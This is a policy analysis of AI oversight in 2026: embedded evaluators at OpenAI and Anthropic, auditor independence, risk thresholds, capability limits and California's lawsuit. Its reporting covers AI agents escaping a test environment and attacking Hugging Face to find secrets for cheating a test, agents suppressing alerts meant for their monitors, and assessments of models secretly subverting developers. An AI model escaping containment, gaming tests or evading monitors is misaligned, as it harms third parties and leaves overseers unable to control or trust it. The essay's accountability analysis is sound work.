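On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they can interview freely |
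| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and how well OpenAI's monitors work | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

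Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that tough tests do not elicit attempts to do so, that models have made no such attempts in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not answer.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are fairly good because readers will at least know when something important is missing.

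The rule about employees is worse because Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The most valuable thing an employee could reveal is something OpenAI would rather not confirm. However, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers could still learn something from a long list of refusals.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,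 and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that the company decides too much of what the investigators see for the investigation to be truly independent. Mowshowitz is more positive, saying that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow, though he thinks the result falls well short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, but he cites a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which a firm that cared only about money would probably have accepted.

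The four agreements cover different questions, so their results shouldn't be added up. If Transluce finds few gaps in OpenAI's tests, that is little evidence about whether METR would find misbehaviour in the training run.

### Anthropic's plans and METR's unpaid review

Anthropic's chief executive had promised embedded evaluators before Altman did. The company is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long run. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because the two companies announced a partnership in 2025 to help large businesses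 adopt Claude.

Anthropic has also discussed a pilot with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

METR took no payment for its review of OpenAI either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and an outside researcher to investigate. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

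The review still told the public a great deal about the scale of the incident. It also shows that an assessor with no financial reason to please a company can still lack the time to do a thorough job. METR works for free because donors fund it. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors can have strong views about AI too, and they can stop giving. METR also had no right to be at OpenAI, so the company could respond to findings it disliked by not inviting METR back.

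### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's review. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and denied having done so (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

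The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members on 8 October. In it, they wrote that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI also says it does not fire people for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged offence was sharing confidential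 information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that lets assessors in needs rules to protect its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence against named people. An independent person could read the evidence and report whether it supports the dismissals, without revealing the details.

The dismissals may weaken the audits whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. But if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any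 substantive conversation, so employees who have just seen three colleagues dismissed may decide not to approach the team.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

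The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

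Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particles in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the worst polluters.

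Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where a plant could no longer drop them for reporting bad news. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Since the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fee or the repeat visits. The repeat visits may be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can get a clear answer by measuring the particles in a chimney again, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The problem of pay is probably worse for AI as a result, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false number.

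### How much should a pass reassure people?

Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a company's safeguards are adequate, and then learns that they have passed an audit. A strict auditor passes 95% of companies with adequate safeguards and 30% of those with inadequate ones. Of every 1,000 companies like this one, 700 have adequate safeguards, and 665 of them pass. Another 300 have inadequate safeguards, and 90 of them pass. The probability that a company that passed has adequate safeguards is therefore

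665/(665 + 90) = 88%

A lenient auditor also passes 95% of the adequate companies, but passes 90% of the inadequate ones, or 270 out of 300. The probability is then

665/(665 + 270) = 71%

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes adequate companies | 95% | 95% |
| Passes inadequate companies | 30% | 90% |
| Reader's confidence after a pass | 88% | 71% |
| Reader's confidence after a fail | 14% | 54% |

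A pass from the lenient auditor adds almost nothing to the reader's confidence, which was already 70%. An auditor this lenient is quite realistic. Even if every violation that Gujarat's old auditors reported was real, they caught only 7 of every 59 plants over the limit and passed the other 88%.

The reader also has to know which kind of auditor the company hired. If the two kinds seem equally likely, a pass raises the reader's confidence only to 79%. So an honest and strict auditor gains a lot by showing the public how often it fails companies, which it can't do if its clients keep its reports secret.

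A pass can lose its value even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company can hire three strict auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and publish only the best result. The chance that at least one of them passes inadequate safeguards is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A pass then raises the reader's confidence in the safeguards to only 78%. Under the accord, companies pick their own auditors and don't have to publish failures, so the public can't tell how many opinions a company sought.

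Even after a company passes the strict audit, the reader can be only 88% confident in it, just short of the 90% needed when misplaced trust does nine times as much harm as well-placed trust does good. Passing a second strict and fully independent audit would raise that confidence to about 96%.

### Pooled funding and licensed auditors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes breaking the link between a company and its auditor in much the same way as the Gujarat experiment did. The leading AI companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, it would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would also rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

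They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They point to Germany's TÜV as a better model, an inspection association that businesses set up after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865.

TÜV's own history shows why it matters who pays the inspectors. In 2018 the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, one of the companies that grew out of those associations, certified that a dam owned by the mining company Vale at Brumadinho was stable. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors say the inspectors gave in to pressure from Vale, which was paying them. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

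A pooled fund could run into antitrust law because competitors would be financing and organising it together, which is partly why Koivula and Tlaie want a separate non-profit to run it. If the fund were voluntary, companies could pay less when its assessors annoyed them, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Random assignment also works much better with dozens of auditors than with the handful of organisations that can currently assess a frontier model, because in such a small group the assessors and companies would soon all know each other.

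Fathom proposed in 2025 that governments license assessors to test companies against safety criteria. It helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that adopts this idea. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for such assessors and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

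Auditors that can lose their licences have more at stake than losing clients, but companies can still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators officially recognised the main credit rating agencies, but banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed. A licensing scheme would avoid this problem more reliably if the regulator or a pooled fund assigned the auditors.

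Licensing also has to exclude bad auditors without excluding nearly everyone. METR and Apollo are small, and rules written for large accounting firms could push them out in favour of firms that know less about AI. A government can easily check that an auditor employs qualified people and owns no shares in the company it audits, but it can't tell whether the auditor too often approves inadequate safeguards until someone decides what counts as adequate.

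## Can technical standards settle how safe is safe enough?

Regulators of older dangerous industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. AI companies have mostly listed the capabilities that worry them and the safeguards they plan, without saying how much risk would be acceptable once those safeguards are in place.

### How older industries put a number on "safe"

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, published in 2001, sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator doesn't usually ask for more precautions. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable.

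The top region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The bottom region covers risks below 1 in a million per year for both groups. Actual risks are usually far below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

HSE has a separate rule that the risk from a single major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This figure was partly a political choice. HSE based it on the risks from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines that people should interpret with common sense.

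Aviation regulators set targets for individual failures. In the United States and Europe, a failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Large aircraft used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

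(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts, and the result is only as reliable as their assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would quickly correct a control system that wrongly pushed the nose down. In 2018 and 2019 two crews failed to do so, and 346 people died.

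Aviation regulators require a strict development process for software that could bring down an aircraft, but they don't set failure rates for software, because code doesn't wear out like a pump. Engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test it thoroughly. This process would be hard to copy for AI models, since they learn their behaviour in training and nobody writes it line by line.

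### Comparing an extinction estimate with the British limit

In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. If the yearly risk p is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.1, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying this way would also be about 1% a year. That is roughly 100 times the British limit for the public and 10,000 times the broadly acceptable level. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the limit.

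But Hubinger's estimate and an engineering failure rate are different kinds of number. Engineers can run a thousand pumps and count the failures, and others can repeat the test. Hubinger's figure is one well-informed person's judgment about the likelihood of something that has never happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% in 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. They were answering somewhat different questions, and no experiment can show whose answer is best.

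The numbers also differ in scope. HSE's limit for big accidents applies to a particular site that inspectors can visit. Hubinger's estimate covers every developer, models that don't exist yet, and whatever governments do in the meantime, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether to allow a single model.

Still, engineers also rely on judgement when they estimate very rare accidents, as the 737 MAX shows. Nor does uncertainty justify carrying on, since HSE's approach requires stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible. Anyone who believes Hubinger's figure would have to reject AI development by the standard Britain applies to a chemical works, although the comparison can't prove that AI development is a hundred times too dangerous.

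### Following one threshold

AI companies mostly ask whether a model can do something dangerous instead of estimating probabilities. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. To test whether a model can give this help, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of making a weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

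Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one, so if better methods and more computing power normally increase effective computing power 9-fold each year, for example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase (9²) in a year.

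METR's review of Anthropic estimated that capabilities overall were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. That range includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it had.

In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction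 of Anthropic's research.

Meeting the threshold calls for more safeguards but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists what the company plans to do and what it thinks every developer should have to show.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model | Ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that even the most capable states couldn't use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe |
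| Employees misuse the model | Logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems check for problems | A strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, would get no significant help |
| The model has dangerous goals | Systematic assessments of its behaviour | A strong argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |
| Users get around its safeguards | Internal testers who find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do | A strong argument that no user, even with a state's backing, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe |

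Most of the plans are tasks that Anthropic can complete, while the recommendations are results that someone would have to demonstrate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished the last task in the plans column, an automated system for finding weaknesses, and compared it with the results of its bounties on biological weapons safeguards. That goal was specific enough to check, but Anthropic did the checking itself.

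The policy also says that Anthropic's risk reports will consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks. HSE warns that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A company that expects its next model to cure cancer can justify a great deal of risk this way.

### Promises that companies have rewritten

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

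In its current policy, Anthropic argues in more detail that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The argument about competition is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the promise conditional then. Dropping it when it became hard to keep gives people a good reason to trust the next one less.

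Anthropic had made a smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude attacks by some employees with access to its systems. It did this about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

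Companies also sometimes slow down voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. OpenAI said it had also paused training of its most capable models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These delays were expensive, so they are better evidence of good intentions than a policy document is, but they are weaker evidence that the models will be safe, because each company decides for itself when it has done enough.

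### Europe's Code of Practice and the standards bodies

The closest thing to a common rule is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the EU AI Office enforces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

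That chapter requires companies to assess at least four risks from their most advanced models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, a company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model.

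However, the companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to justify their choices to the AI Office, but the Code sets no numerical limit like Britain's 1 in 10,000. Two companies could therefore set quite different limits for the same danger, and the AI Office would have to argue with the laxer one about its reasoning.

The official standards bodies haven't filled this gap. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, are working on standards for the AI Act, but mainly for uses such as hiring software. They missed their original 2025 deadline. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lets auditors certify that an organisation has an orderly system for managing AI risks. A company could qualify while accepting a large risk if it had documented the decision properly. In the US, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks explicitly lets others decide how much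 risk to tolerate.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator must make the case, and the regulator must accept it before the platform can operate. This approach suits AI fairly well, because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which tests will matter for the next model.

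Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) takes much the same form. Its argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against people's intentions has eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and tests of the models. Anthropic concludes from each only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

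Four such judgements support the conclusion "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, and one hidden flaw could undermine several of them. The report warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Setting out the argument this way lets critics challenge one claim without disputing the whole report.

But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that a plane with a 30-year record must be safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs a sceptical reader with the power to reject it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has that power over an oil platform,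 but no US agency clearly has it over an AI model.

### The dispute over capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

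log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. This gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

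Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main problem is that it only reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models:

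| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek high scores in ways nobody intended. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Kaplan would combine several safeguards, including benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working within the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

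The two proposals are similar, since Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and wanted to use it with other measurements. Neither solves the problem of verification. As InfoCom notes, outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because the company calculated them on its own internal code. A company that used different text would also get different scores. An outside assessor could perhaps test every company's models on the same secret text.

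Older measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, have problems too. California's 2025 AI safety law counts only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations as frontier models, but IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer.

All of these measures assess what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. To justify a limit of 0.70 on the basis of risk, companies would need to know how likely a catastrophe is at that level.

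### Who should choose the acceptable level?

Experts are the best people to estimate a risk, but how much of it to accept also depends on who benefits and who might die. Someone can believe the experts' estimate and still not want to bear the risk. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act in effect treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Laux and his colleagues think this idea of trust is too simple, and doubt that it will make people's trust match what AI systems deserve.

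HSE accepts that its decisions have to reflect society's values. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, it consulted the public about licensing companies that run adventure activities. Few people had died in such activities, so the death toll alone did little to justify a licensing scheme. The public wanted one anyway, and the government introduced it. Parents can reasonably expect an unusually high standard of care from people who take their children out to sea, even if, as an economist might argue, the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

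The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends that officials involve the public alongside their technical analysis. The Health and Safety Executive's 1992 document on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations, written for the general public, explains that the same limits needn't apply to every other industry. So even if a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is the right limit for a power station, someone would still have to decide whether it is right for AI.

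OpenAI agrees that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but proposes that companies start by agreeing on standards. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) reports that Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small". That isn't a level anyone can check. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, pointing out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow down.

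A legislature could choose the acceptable level of risk after consulting the public, and leave experts to turn it into tests. That worked reasonably well for Canvey Island, where the people at risk could vote for the Parliament that discussed the danger. But most of the people an American AI model could kill cannot vote in American elections.

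## Who can be made to answer when something goes wrong?

California and the European Union can now demand explanations from AI companies and fine them, and California has taken OpenAI to court. These powers suit small harms much better than catastrophes, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. The public also sees very little of what companies report to governments.

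Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely supplying information. A company that publishes a frank account of its mistakes is accountable only if someone has the power to question it and act on the answers.

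### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

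Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the following week, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's Office states in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

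The first public explanation came from the victim, a technology company with good security staff. Less expert victims may take longer to notice. OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but the press didn't report it until late September. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

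OpenAI has explained a good deal since then. It let METR investigate, and on 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts meant for their monitors. Outsiders can read these accounts and compare their dates with those of the events, but they can't tell what the accounts leave out.

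People also disagree about how to explain the attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue" because OpenAI had given them a hacking task and reduced their usual restrictions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly called the attack predictable. The wording matters for accountability because describing the models as having a will of their own draws attention away from the people who designed the test.

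### Questions that OpenAI had to answer

A company can ignore questions from journalists and campaigners, but California Attorney General Bonta's questions to OpenAI had legal force. He opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Other states have also pressed OpenAI for information, and a coalition of attorneys general accuses it of failing to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

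Under questioning, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

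*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. The public can't tell who is right because it can't see the full exchange, but a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing.

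Bonta's office has tried to get better at questioning AI companies. In November 2025 it was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It also has some reason to go easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit against OpenAI is therefore fairly good evidence of independence, although Bonta is elected and many voters are angry with AI companies.

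### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The state could win on the allegation about OpenAI's promises even if the attack had done no damage, because that allegation concerns whether the company told the truth.

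The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California used it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but two years later Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson.

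The state wants a court order to make OpenAI test its models safely. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would be trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

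OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed hacks by their own systems. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them.

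Four non-profits brought a wider case a few days before the state did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike Bonta, the non-profits and other private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so fear of AI isn't enough.

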